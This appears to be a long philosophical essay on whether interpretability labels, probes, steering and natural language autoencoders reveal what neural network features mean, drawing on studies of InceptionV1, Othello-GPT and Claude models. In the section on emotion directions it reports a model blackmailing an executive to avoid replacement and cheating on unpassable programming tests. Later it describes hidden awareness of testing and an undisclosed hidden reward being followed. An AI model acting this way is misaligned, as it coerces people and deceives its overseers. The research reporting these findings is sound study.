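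On the teleosemantic view, nothing in a random model has a function, so its units are not about anything, however well their labels fit. On the derived view, units in trained and random models have the same status, because people labelled both. Anyone who thinks that features have content in trained models but not in random ones needs evidence other than the labels' scores.

Labels do not fit everything equally well. An early study of image models, Bau (2017), compared individual units with random combinations of units from the same trained network and found the individual units significantly more interpretable. Training therefore makes human concepts fit the individual units better. But Bau (2017) varied the units within one trained model, whereas Heap and colleagues varied the model, and a labelling method can pass one test and fail the other.

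Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting point. Only about 30% of the units had a close counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different starting point, even though both autoencoders reconstructed the same activations. One autoencoder might have units for dogs and wolves where the other has units for pets and wild animals, and all four labels could score well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a set of units is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than the complete list of a model's features. This is consistent with the view of Williams and colleagues, who expect more than one good division. But it is a problem for anyone who says that the model itself has the concept on the label, because the units differed while the model stayed the same.

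### Opposites, beagles and animals

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, March 2026) tests labels for relations between words, where a shallow reading and a deeper one lead to different predictions. The study used 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a large database of English, for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (the second word is more general, as in "dog" and "animal") and hyponyms (the second is more specific, as in "dog" and "beagle"). Another 1,000 pairs were unrelated. Diera and Scherp put each pair into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained linear probes to classify the relation from the activations, with no word shared between training and test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models, accuracy at the best layer was 98% for antonyms, 84% for hyponyms, 75% for hypernyms and 74% for synonyms. Guessing among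 the five options would give 20%.

The activations may not represent hyponymy. Hyponymy has a direction, so Diera and Scherp reversed the pairs and swapped the labels to match, turning "dog, beagle" into the hypernym pair "beagle, dog". A probe that had learned the relation should do equally well on both. When hyponym pairs were reversed, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% in Llama and from 74% to 45% in GPT-2. Accuracy on hypernym pairs fell by only 7 to 9 points, and accuracy on unrelated pairs in Llama did not fall.

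In Llama, the probe recognised 88% of the original hypernym pairs but only 65% of those made by reversing hyponym pairs, even though the relation is the same in both groups. The probe must therefore rely partly on something else, perhaps the kinds of words that WordNet tends to list in each position. The label "hyponymy" fitted the original test well but does not quite describe what the probe had found.

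Diera and Scherp also used a sparse autoencoder to look for the units behind each relation. In Llama, they chose the 256 units with the most weight in the probe for each relation and added them to the activations for unrelated pairs. The share of pairs that the probe assigned to that relation rose by 66 to 79 percentage points, while random sets of units had less than a tenth of the effect. The rise is unsurprising because they chose the units for their weight in the probe, but the same procedure raised the share by at most 9 points in GPT-2. They measured the effect only on the probe and make no claim about the model's output.

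### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known neuron with a disputed label is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it a standard example of a neuron with several unrelated meanings. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, quotes the paper's label: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Olah and colleagues rejected the suggestion that it responded to something cats and cars have in common.

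The researchers accepted a disjunctive label for the neuron, "cats or cars". They could have called it a cat detector that often mistakes cars for cats, but cars activated it too regularly for that to be plausible. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to store than neurons will put unrelated concepts on the same neuron. Much of the later work on sparse autoencoders was meant to separate those concepts.

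Cammarata, who helped make the neuron famous, now calls the old reading an error and thinks the neuron responds to V shapes. The new evidence comes from better pictures of what activates it, as 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Researchers had used an algorithm that adjusts an image to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's group kept the algorithm closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what pushes the neuron in the negative direction. The positive side responded to foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the pointed fronts of cars and the V of water from a fireboat, and the negative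 side to round faces, balls and wheels.

The label changed, but InceptionV1's weights are the same as in 2020, so any given photograph still produces the same activation at this neuron. Firing on a fox was a false alarm under the old label, since a fox is neither a cat nor a car, but is correct under the new one. Firing on a cat with a round face would now be an error, though it was correct under the old label.

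"V shape" is the better label by ordinary standards because it is shorter, covers the fox and the fireboat, and explains why round things have the opposite effect. The fireboat is strong support for the label if Cammarata used the label to predict that a fireboat would activate the neuron. It is weaker support if he found the fireboat first and then looked for what it had in common with a cat, because people who try hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things.

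He uses the neuron as part of a larger argument that networks don't pack unrelated concepts together. According to 高, he also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If the superposition theory were right, each of the ten should have taken on several unrelated jobs. Instead, they stayed interpretable and covered more, with one neuron replacing ten that had each detected curves at a different angle. Nobody would call nine of those angles errors, even though "a curve at any of these ten angles" is also a disjunction.

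Other researchers doubt the larger argument. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall state of interpretability. In these remarks, none of the three disputes the V shape. But Potts has a point about content, because the new label still doesn't settle what the neuron is about. It might be about V-shaped outlines in the image or about pointed objects in the scene. If the neuron responds to a round cushion that makes a V-shaped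 outline because it is half hidden behind a chair, its response is right on the first reading and wrong on the second.

Sometimes the texts that activate a neuron have nothing obvious in common until one looks at how the neuron affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description, written from the texts that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John. Cammarata reports that when an automated tool assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, the neuron was often predicting the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Another of his neurons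 at first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and is connected to it only by the way the neuron developed.

### What the four views make of the neuron

On the derived view, the neuron was about cats and cars in 2020 and is about V shapes now, because people have changed how they use it as evidence. This makes it odd that Cammarata calls the old label an error. A defender of the view can answer that the old label was wrong, but only about the neuron's activity, since anyone who relied on it would have expected the neuron not to respond to a fireboat.

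For Dennett, the V pattern was real in 2020 although nobody had noticed it, so the researchers were wrong about content as well. If someone later finds a still better description, Cammarata was wrong too. Egan would probably think the difference matters less. "V shape" is close to a mathematical description of what the neuron computes, and "cat or car" is a gloss for people who want to know how the network classifies photographs. The gloss is less accurate, but it may still be the description they need.

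The structural view can account for the negative side. A neuron that distinguishes pointed shapes from round ones has a place in an ordering of shapes, which the label "cat or car" left out. But outlines in an image and objects in a scene have much the same ordering, so we can't tell from these relations which of the two the neuron is about. Finding the same neuron in other networks wouldn't help either.

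On one version of teleosemantics, the old label might have been right. The neuron is in the same position as the state in the frog's brain. Neander's approach favours the V shape as its content, because that is what the mechanism responds to. On Millikan's approach, the content depends on what made the response useful to the later layers. Training rewarded InceptionV1 for naming what was in a photograph, not for finding a V. If the connections from this neuron survived because they helped the network recognise cats and cars, then cats and cars could be its content, just as food could be in the frog's case, and the fireboat would be a false alarm. Cammarata's images don't settle which account is right, because they show what activates the neuron but not which of its effects training preserved, or why.

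## Whether changing a feature and changing behaviour shows what the feature means

Cammarata's pictures show what activates a neuron but not how the activation affects the rest of the network, which interventions can show. Researchers who steer or patch a feature often reason that if feature F meant X, changing F would change the output in a particular way. When the output does change that way, they conclude that F means X.

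If changing a feature changes a model's behaviour, that doesn't prove the feature has a particular meaning, because something other than its meaning could explain the change. Opening a tap makes water flow, but the tap's position doesn't mean "water is flowing", because an open tap isn't wrong when the mains are off. The result can still be good evidence of what the feature means if the experiment makes other explanations unlikely.

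### An altered disc in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A version trained on games using only three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

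Li and colleagues then trained a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

The intervention gave the model part of a game and adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe reported a different disc on one square, such as black instead of white on E6. The list of moves stayed the same. If later layers work out the legal moves from this internal board, the model should predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

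Li and colleagues scored each case by taking the model's N highest-ranked moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and adding the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. If four moves are legal and the model's top four contain three of them, the score is 2. Over 1,000 cases the average was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, they altered the board to a position that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have been recalling a game with that position. The average there was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

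However, later layers have other sources of information besides the internal board. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc after a change at a single layer. Li and colleagues got their best results by repeating the change at five layers.

The 2022 interventions worked even though their label was not the best description of what the model encodes. That study had found that linear probes read the board poorly, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well when trained to detect discs that belong to the player about to move, rather than black discs. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which extends the research to several other language models, describes the linear representation as closely related to the original one. The interventions still worked because, in any single position,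 "black" and "mine" pick out either the same discs or exactly opposite ones, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner.

### From Texas to California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced part of the model with a substitute built from 30 million features, then traced which features strengthened which others on a given prompt. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The trace suggested that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut alongside these steps.

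Because the substitute is imperfect, Lindsey and colleagues treated the trace as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. They labelled the features before measuring the effects of any intervention. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

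This result is better evidence of content than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. There, the model would have written about the bridge even if the feature only made words about the bridge more likely. Here, features that only promoted words associated with California might have led to "Los Angeles" or "Hollywood". To get "Sacramento", later layers had to combine the California features with the prompt's request for a capital. The result still fits more than one label, since "Texas" and "the state governed from Austin" predict the same answer. Asking for the state's largest city or its neighbours would show whether the features do more than help find capitals.

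The published cases are also more favourable than most, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They needed stronger interventions when they swapped in places other than US states. Their intervention method guarantees some of the predicted effects between features in earlier layers, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

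Another of their experiments shows that a correct label can leave out whether the model is reading a word or planning to write it. The model was writing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the line ending in "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. The "green" feature also fires when the model reads the word "green". It might be a mistake if the feature fired while the model was reading "grain", but if it fired at the line break and the line then ended with another word, the model would have abandoned a plan without being wrong about anything. This is Chalmers's distinction between a content and the attitude a system takes to it.

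### Effects through dormant pathways

Inferring what a feature means from an intervention assumes that the change works through a route the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, uses a network of three hidden units to show how this assumption can fail. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, meaning it is always 0. The third copies the input and passes it on. The output is twice the second unit plus the third.

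An input of 1 gives the units the values (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally along the first two units, using its value from the second run in the first. The two runs differ along this direction only because the first unit differs. But a change along the direction has to move both units equally, so the patch adds 2 to each:

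(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is now 5, as if the researcher had patched the third unit. She would naturally conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although in normal operation nothing along it affects the output. If she replaced both units completely with their values from the second run, she would get (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, which reveals the problem.

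*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case that Makelov and colleagues found in a language model that had to choose between two names. Patching one direction in a component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole component increased it by 8%. This comparison alone can't reliably show whether a direction is genuine, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. Avoiding extreme values doesn't help either, because the change along a direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it is never larger than the difference between the two natural activations it comes from.

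Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. A pathway that is dormant on the examples in one experiment might be active on others, in which case the intervention has found something the model uses for other tasks. The toy network has no other examples, so if content depends on use, the patched direction has no content, even though the intervention on it succeeded perfectly.

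### Mappings that fit any network

Researchers often don't know in advance which pattern to change, so they search for it. They write down an algorithm that the model might be following and train a mapping between the model's activations and the algorithm's variables. The mapping is usually linear, so each variable corresponds to a set of directions. They change a variable in the algorithm to the value it would have for another input, make the corresponding change in the model, and check whether the two outputs agree. If the outputs agree nearly every time, the researchers conclude that the model implements the algorithm.

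*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a restriction of this kind, the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses, because a perfect mapping exists between the network and any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. The network must also solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly speaking, a mapping with no limit on its complexity can work out the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose an activation that produces that output. Researchers would then be crediting the model with a computation that the mapping performs.

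Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the answer. With a flexible mapping, the agreement reached 100% for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping gave almost perfect agreement at every stage of training.

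Linear mappings followed the model's own progress much more closely, which is a reason to prefer them. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this preference formally, and the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did. Allowing only linear mappings may exclude little of importance so far, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a non-linear form. Testing the mapping on new material is a more principled safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used names that had not appeared in the mapping's training, agreement was low.

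The result casts less doubt on the Othello and Texas experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained their mappings on the same outputs the mappings had to produce. Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read boards and checked the model's moves afterwards, so the probe could not have learned which moves to produce. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels before they saw any effects.

### Moving an activation between models

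An intervention can also push the output towards the right subject without conveying what the original state was about. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (August 2026), Cárdenas Piepereit tried to transfer activations from one small open model to another. A separate network learned to convert the first model's activation for a question into the second model's format. On 20 new questions, the converted activation was closest to the second model's own activation for the same question 45–50% of the time in three pairs of models, compared with 5% by chance.

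The harder test was to insert the converted activation while the second model was completing the bare prompt "Answer:". The transfer counted as a success if the second model's activations for the resulting text were closer to those for the original question than to those for any of the 19 other questions. In one pair, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, and none did when the activation came from the wrong question. The other two pairs showed no effect. Even in the successful trials, the text usually didn't answer the question. After a transfer from "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle. After a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have.

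Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the transfer moved a vehicle but not its content. The evidence is weak, since the 30 trials were ten questions repeated three times and the corrected p-value was 0.047. The examples also don't fully support the conclusion. Counting legs is fairly close to counting wheels, so part of the content may have survived, and the conversion produced a new list of numbers, so the vehicle did not simply move. But the experiment shows that an activation can have a specific, measurable effect even when the answer is lost. Steering has the same weakness when researchers judge success by whether the output is on the right topic.

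### When the feature is wrong and behaviour follows it

A more demanding experiment puts the feature and the input in conflict. If a feature represents X, there should be cases in which the feature is active, X is absent, and the model behaves as if X were present. This is close to Harding's third test, and it checks whether the feature can misrepresent the input.

In the Othello and Texas studies, researchers ran a version of this test by planting errors in the model's internal state. In the first, the list of moves puts a white disc on E6, but the altered internal board has a black one, and the model chooses moves that fit a black disc there. In the second, the prompt mentions Dallas, but the altered features indicate California, and the model names Sacramento. Both outputs follow the internal state rather than the text. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the steered model's claim to be the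 Golden Gate Bridge also raises the question of correct and incorrect application. But the obvious error in that case is in the model's English sentence, so it is unclear whether the feature misrepresented what the conversation was about or only made certain words very likely.

Planted errors show that later layers rely on the state, but not that the state was supposed to be accurate. An error that the model makes by itself would be a better case. Othello-GPT may offer some, since the version trained on championship games suggests an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Researchers could read the internal board at each of these moves and check whether the move would be legal on that board. If it usually would, a mistaken internal board explains the illegal move, but if the internal board is usually right, the error arises later.

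The closest example in a large model comes from Lindsey and colleagues' work on invented answers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features associated with familiar names suppress the features that make the model decline questions by default. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his familiar name activated features for a known answer, although the model didn't know the answer. If those features mean "the answer is known", they were inaccurate and the model acted on the error. If they mean "this name is familiar", they were accurate and later layers relied on them too much. Suppressing the features would make the model more cautious on either reading, so an intervention can't show which reading is correct.

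*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, shows how much else a researcher would need to check. It proposes that an internal state must meet four conditions to count as a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is stronger for true sentences than for false ones, and labels it "true". For accuracy, its readings should mostly match the facts on subjects the model can be expected to know. For coherence, the readings should be consistent with one another. If the direction assigns 0.9 to "Lima is in Peru" and 0.6 to "Lima is not in Peru", the total is 1.5 instead of 1, so the readings can't both be degrees of belief. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth often failed on negated sentences. For uniformity, the same direction should work for medicine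 as well as geography.

Only the condition of use requires an intervention. The researcher could strengthen the direction while the model reads "Lima is in Chile", then ask which currency a visitor to Lima needs. If the model answers "Chilean pesos", it has used the false claim to answer a different question. If it only agrees that Lima is in Chile, the direction might instead mean "agree with the last sentence", which would have the same effect on a direct question. The other conditions help to rule out such alternative meanings. The accuracy condition also limits how often a direction can be wrong and still keep its label, because a direction that is wrong about most sentences probably doesn't mean "true".

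The Othello board does fairly well by these standards. The probe's readings are accurate, and the model uses the states behind them. Uniformity is easy to achieve when the only subject is a board of 64 similar squares. Coherence is harder to judge. The probe forces its probabilities for each square to add up to 1, and the later layers readily used boards that no game could produce. But after a disc was changed at one layer, the model restored the original, which resembles someone correcting a belief that conflicts with the evidence. None of this settles whether the states are about a board or about the list of moves. If they are about either, they can be wrong, and Li and colleagues have shown what the model does when they are wrong.

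### Information about fear, representing fear and being afraid

The same questions matter morally when the label names an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues used their emotion directions to steer a model in a test of blackmail. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the test. The model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, at a twentieth of the typical length of an activation, raised this to 72%. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" at the same strength lowered it to 0%.

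They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Going from subtracting the "desperate" direction to adding it, this time at a tenth of the typical length, raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning, so the direction affects more than the tone of the text.

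A label such as "urgent" would predict these rates about as well as "desperate" does. The differences between emotions are better evidence for the labels. A little anger made blackmail more common, but strong anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" led to more blackmail, with fewer moral doubts in the reasoning. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. This whole pattern is much harder to explain than a single rate without something like the emotions the labels name.

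Three claims about fear are easy to confuse: that the model has information about fear, that it represents fear, and that it is afraid.

The model almost certainly has information about fear. The "afraid" direction is active when a user writes that someone is breaking into her apartment and her phone is almost dead. In a version of the Tylenol test where the user reports feeling great, the "terrified" direction is more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg.

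The model plausibly also represents fear, but the experiments don't settle what the representation is about. The user who took 8,000 mg isn't frightened, so the "terrified" direction would be wrong if it stood for the user's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. It could also be a forecast of the reply. Across several conversations, the strength of the emotion directions during the reply correlated more closely with their strength just before it (0.87) than with their strength at the end of the user's message (0.59).

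To help separate these readings, researchers could add the "terrified" direction after a user reports a safe dose, then ask the model in neutral words whether the dose exceeds the recommended limit. If the model says it does, the direction works as an assessment of danger, which is false in this case. If the model gives the right answer in a frightened tone, the direction is more likely to concern how the reply should sound. Tests of blackmail and cheating can't separate the readings this way, because those behaviours are neither true nor false.

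None of these results shows that the model is afraid, and Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't address whether it has experiences. The same directions are active whether the emotion belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. If activity in the "afraid" direction were enough for fear, the model would be afraid whenever it processed a story about a frightened character. A novelist may be calm while writing such a character, even though the writing requires a concept of fear that affects every line the character speaks.

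Human fear usually lasts for a while, so Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a state that tracks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation. They trained a probe that identified hidden emotions well above chance on dialogues like those it was trained on, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers don't rule out a lasting state in some other form, and they point out that a language model can draw on earlier tokens at any point, so persistence may be the wrong thing to require.

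Functionalists, who define fear by its causes and effects, can treat the steering results as relevant to whether a model is afraid. Adding the "desperate" direction made the model act somewhat as a desperate person would. But the directions capture only part of what fear does in people, and they aren't tied to one subject whose safety is at stake. Those who think fear also requires a feeling will want a different kind of evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between attributing agency, such as planning and self-control, and attributing experience, such as pain, and notes that agency doesn't automatically imply experience, welfare or moral standing.

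A developer who wants to prevent blackmail can monitor the "desperate" direction without settling what the direction means, because it only has to predict what the model will do. Whether steering a model towards terror could wrong it depends on whether the model can be afraid, and the steering experiments provide the least evidence for that claim.

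## Whether translating activations into sentences recovers their meaning

Chalmers wanted interpretability to find whole claims rather than single concepts such as "desperate". Researchers have since trained language models to describe activations in full sentences. If such a sentence translates an activation, the two have the same content, so the activation is wrong whenever the sentence is. But a sentence can carry a lot of information about an activation without translating it.

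### Training two models to agree on a description

The most developed of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the activation has to pass through text instead of a few active units. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, computes a list of numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making this list as close as possible to the original activation.

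The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense because they had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the answers. This initial training gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 by favouring the verbaliser's descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

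### What the descriptions get right and wrong

A high score doesn't show that a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in cases where they could expect certain information to be present. On five such tests, the descriptions for three Claude models became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% in Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a classification test.

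They also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the share of flagged conversations, and rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic tended to lower it. Both effects were in the expected direction, though nobody can check what the model really suspected.

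The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records included the false statement that the text cited a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstructions improved. A pair of models can therefore get better at passing information through English without writing fewer false sentences.

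### When "cat" and "tax" change places

Bruner complained that measures of information are indifferent to meaning, and the reconstruction score is a measure of this kind. Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) on passages about cats and (0, 1) on passages about taxes, and that they are equally common. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. The verbaliser writes "cat" for the first and "tax" for the second. The reconstructor turns "cat" into (0.9, 0.1) and "tax" into (0.1, 0.9). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in both cases, so the score is

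1 − 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.96.

If the two words are swapped throughout, the verbaliser writes "tax" for cats and "cat" for taxes, while the reconstructor turns "tax" into (0.9, 0.1) and "cat" into (0.1, 0.9). Each reconstructed activation is the same as before, so the score is still 0.96, but every description is false if the words have their usual meanings.

If only the verbaliser swaps the words, the cat activation comes back as (0.1, 0.9). The squared error is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, and the score falls to 1 − 1.62 / 0.5 = −2.24. The score is therefore low when the two models use words differently from each other. But it would be just as high as with ordinary English if both models used a private code in which "the user seems anxious" meant that a bracket was still open. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable or semantically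 related to the activation.

### What ties the words to English

The strongest protection against a private code is where training starts. Both models are copies of one that already uses "cat" as English speakers do, and the notes from Opus 4.5 pair activations with ordinary English. To reach the swapped code, the two models would have to pass through codes that score lower. If the verbaliser used each word half the time for each activation, the words would carry no information, the reconstructor could do no better than predict the mean, and the score would be 0. Training favours higher scores, so it discourages a path that drops from 0.96 to 0 before returning to 0.96.

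The starting point is also needed in practice. In early experiments without the notes, some pairs ended up exchanging garbled text while their scores rose.

Training also includes a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Penalties of this kind usually hold a model close to its starting state. Suppose the original verbaliser writes "cat" for the cat activation with probability 0.99 and "tax" with probability 0.01, and the swapped one reverses these. The divergence is

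0.99 × log₂(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 6.5 bits,

compared with 0 for a verbaliser that keeps to its original usage. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of English, but only because the original verbaliser wrote English. It can't correct mistakes that the verbaliser made from the start. It also allows some drift, since a phrase the verbaliser rarely needs could take on a new use at little cost, and the quality of the writing did decline steadily during training.

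To check for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the wording of the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which rules out codes that depend on exact wording. If the reconstructor had only learned to associate the string "tax" with cats, the French "impôt" would have produced the tax activation and a large error. But a reconstructor could represent both words as being about taxes and then swap the numbers for taxes and cats in its last step. Paraphrase and translation would not reveal this swap, because it would affect every word for taxes in the same way.

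A check against the model's behaviour would expose even this swap. A researcher could change "tax" to "cat" in the description of an activation, have the reconstructor produce numbers from both versions, and add the difference to the model's own activation. The model should then write about cats, but under the swapped code it would write about taxes.

For the couplet about the man who grabs a carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the activation at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrot" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". With strong enough steering, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5 but not in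 Opus 4.6.

An edit that inserts the word "mouse" may simply make "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for a random odd number, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of the model's activations at the end of that line so that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the resulting difference in activations made odd answers more common, more effectively than steering with a random direction. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the model had to combine the changed reward with the rest of the prompt. However, the result depended on details of the set-up, and the original behaviour did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

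Together, these reasons make a wholesale swap very unlikely and give good grounds for reading common words in their usual sense. They are weaker for rare words and fine distinctions, which nobody has checked individually against behaviour. None of them comes from the reconstruction score, which was the same for both codes.

### Describing an activation and translating it

Even if every word in a description has its usual meaning, so that the sentence has content, the activation it describes might not. One could train a similar pair of models on tree rings. The first would turn ring widths into "three dry summers, then a wet one", and the second would rebuild the widths from that sentence. The sentence might be true and the rebuilt widths very accurate, but nobody would conclude that the tree had recorded a claim about the weather. The rings carry information about rainfall, which the sentence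 puts into words. On the derived view, the same is true of activations, and the verbaliser only writes the interpretation faster than a person would.

To distinguish translation from description, we need a case in which the activation is wrong about the text and the description conveys the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't find such cases by counting false claims, because they check each claim against the text the model was reading. If the model mistakenly represented a text as quoting a particular king, a faithful translation would mention the king, and the judge would count him as the verbaliser's invention. Deleting claims gives a hint about whether the false ones are inventions or faithful translations of the model's errors. Removing false claims hurt the reconstruction less than removing true ones, as one would expect if the false claims were invented. But removing false claims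 related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones, so some false claims do carry information about the activation.

The best candidate for an error in the activation itself comes from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker even before that word appeared, and changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language the model later used and almost never to other foreign languages.

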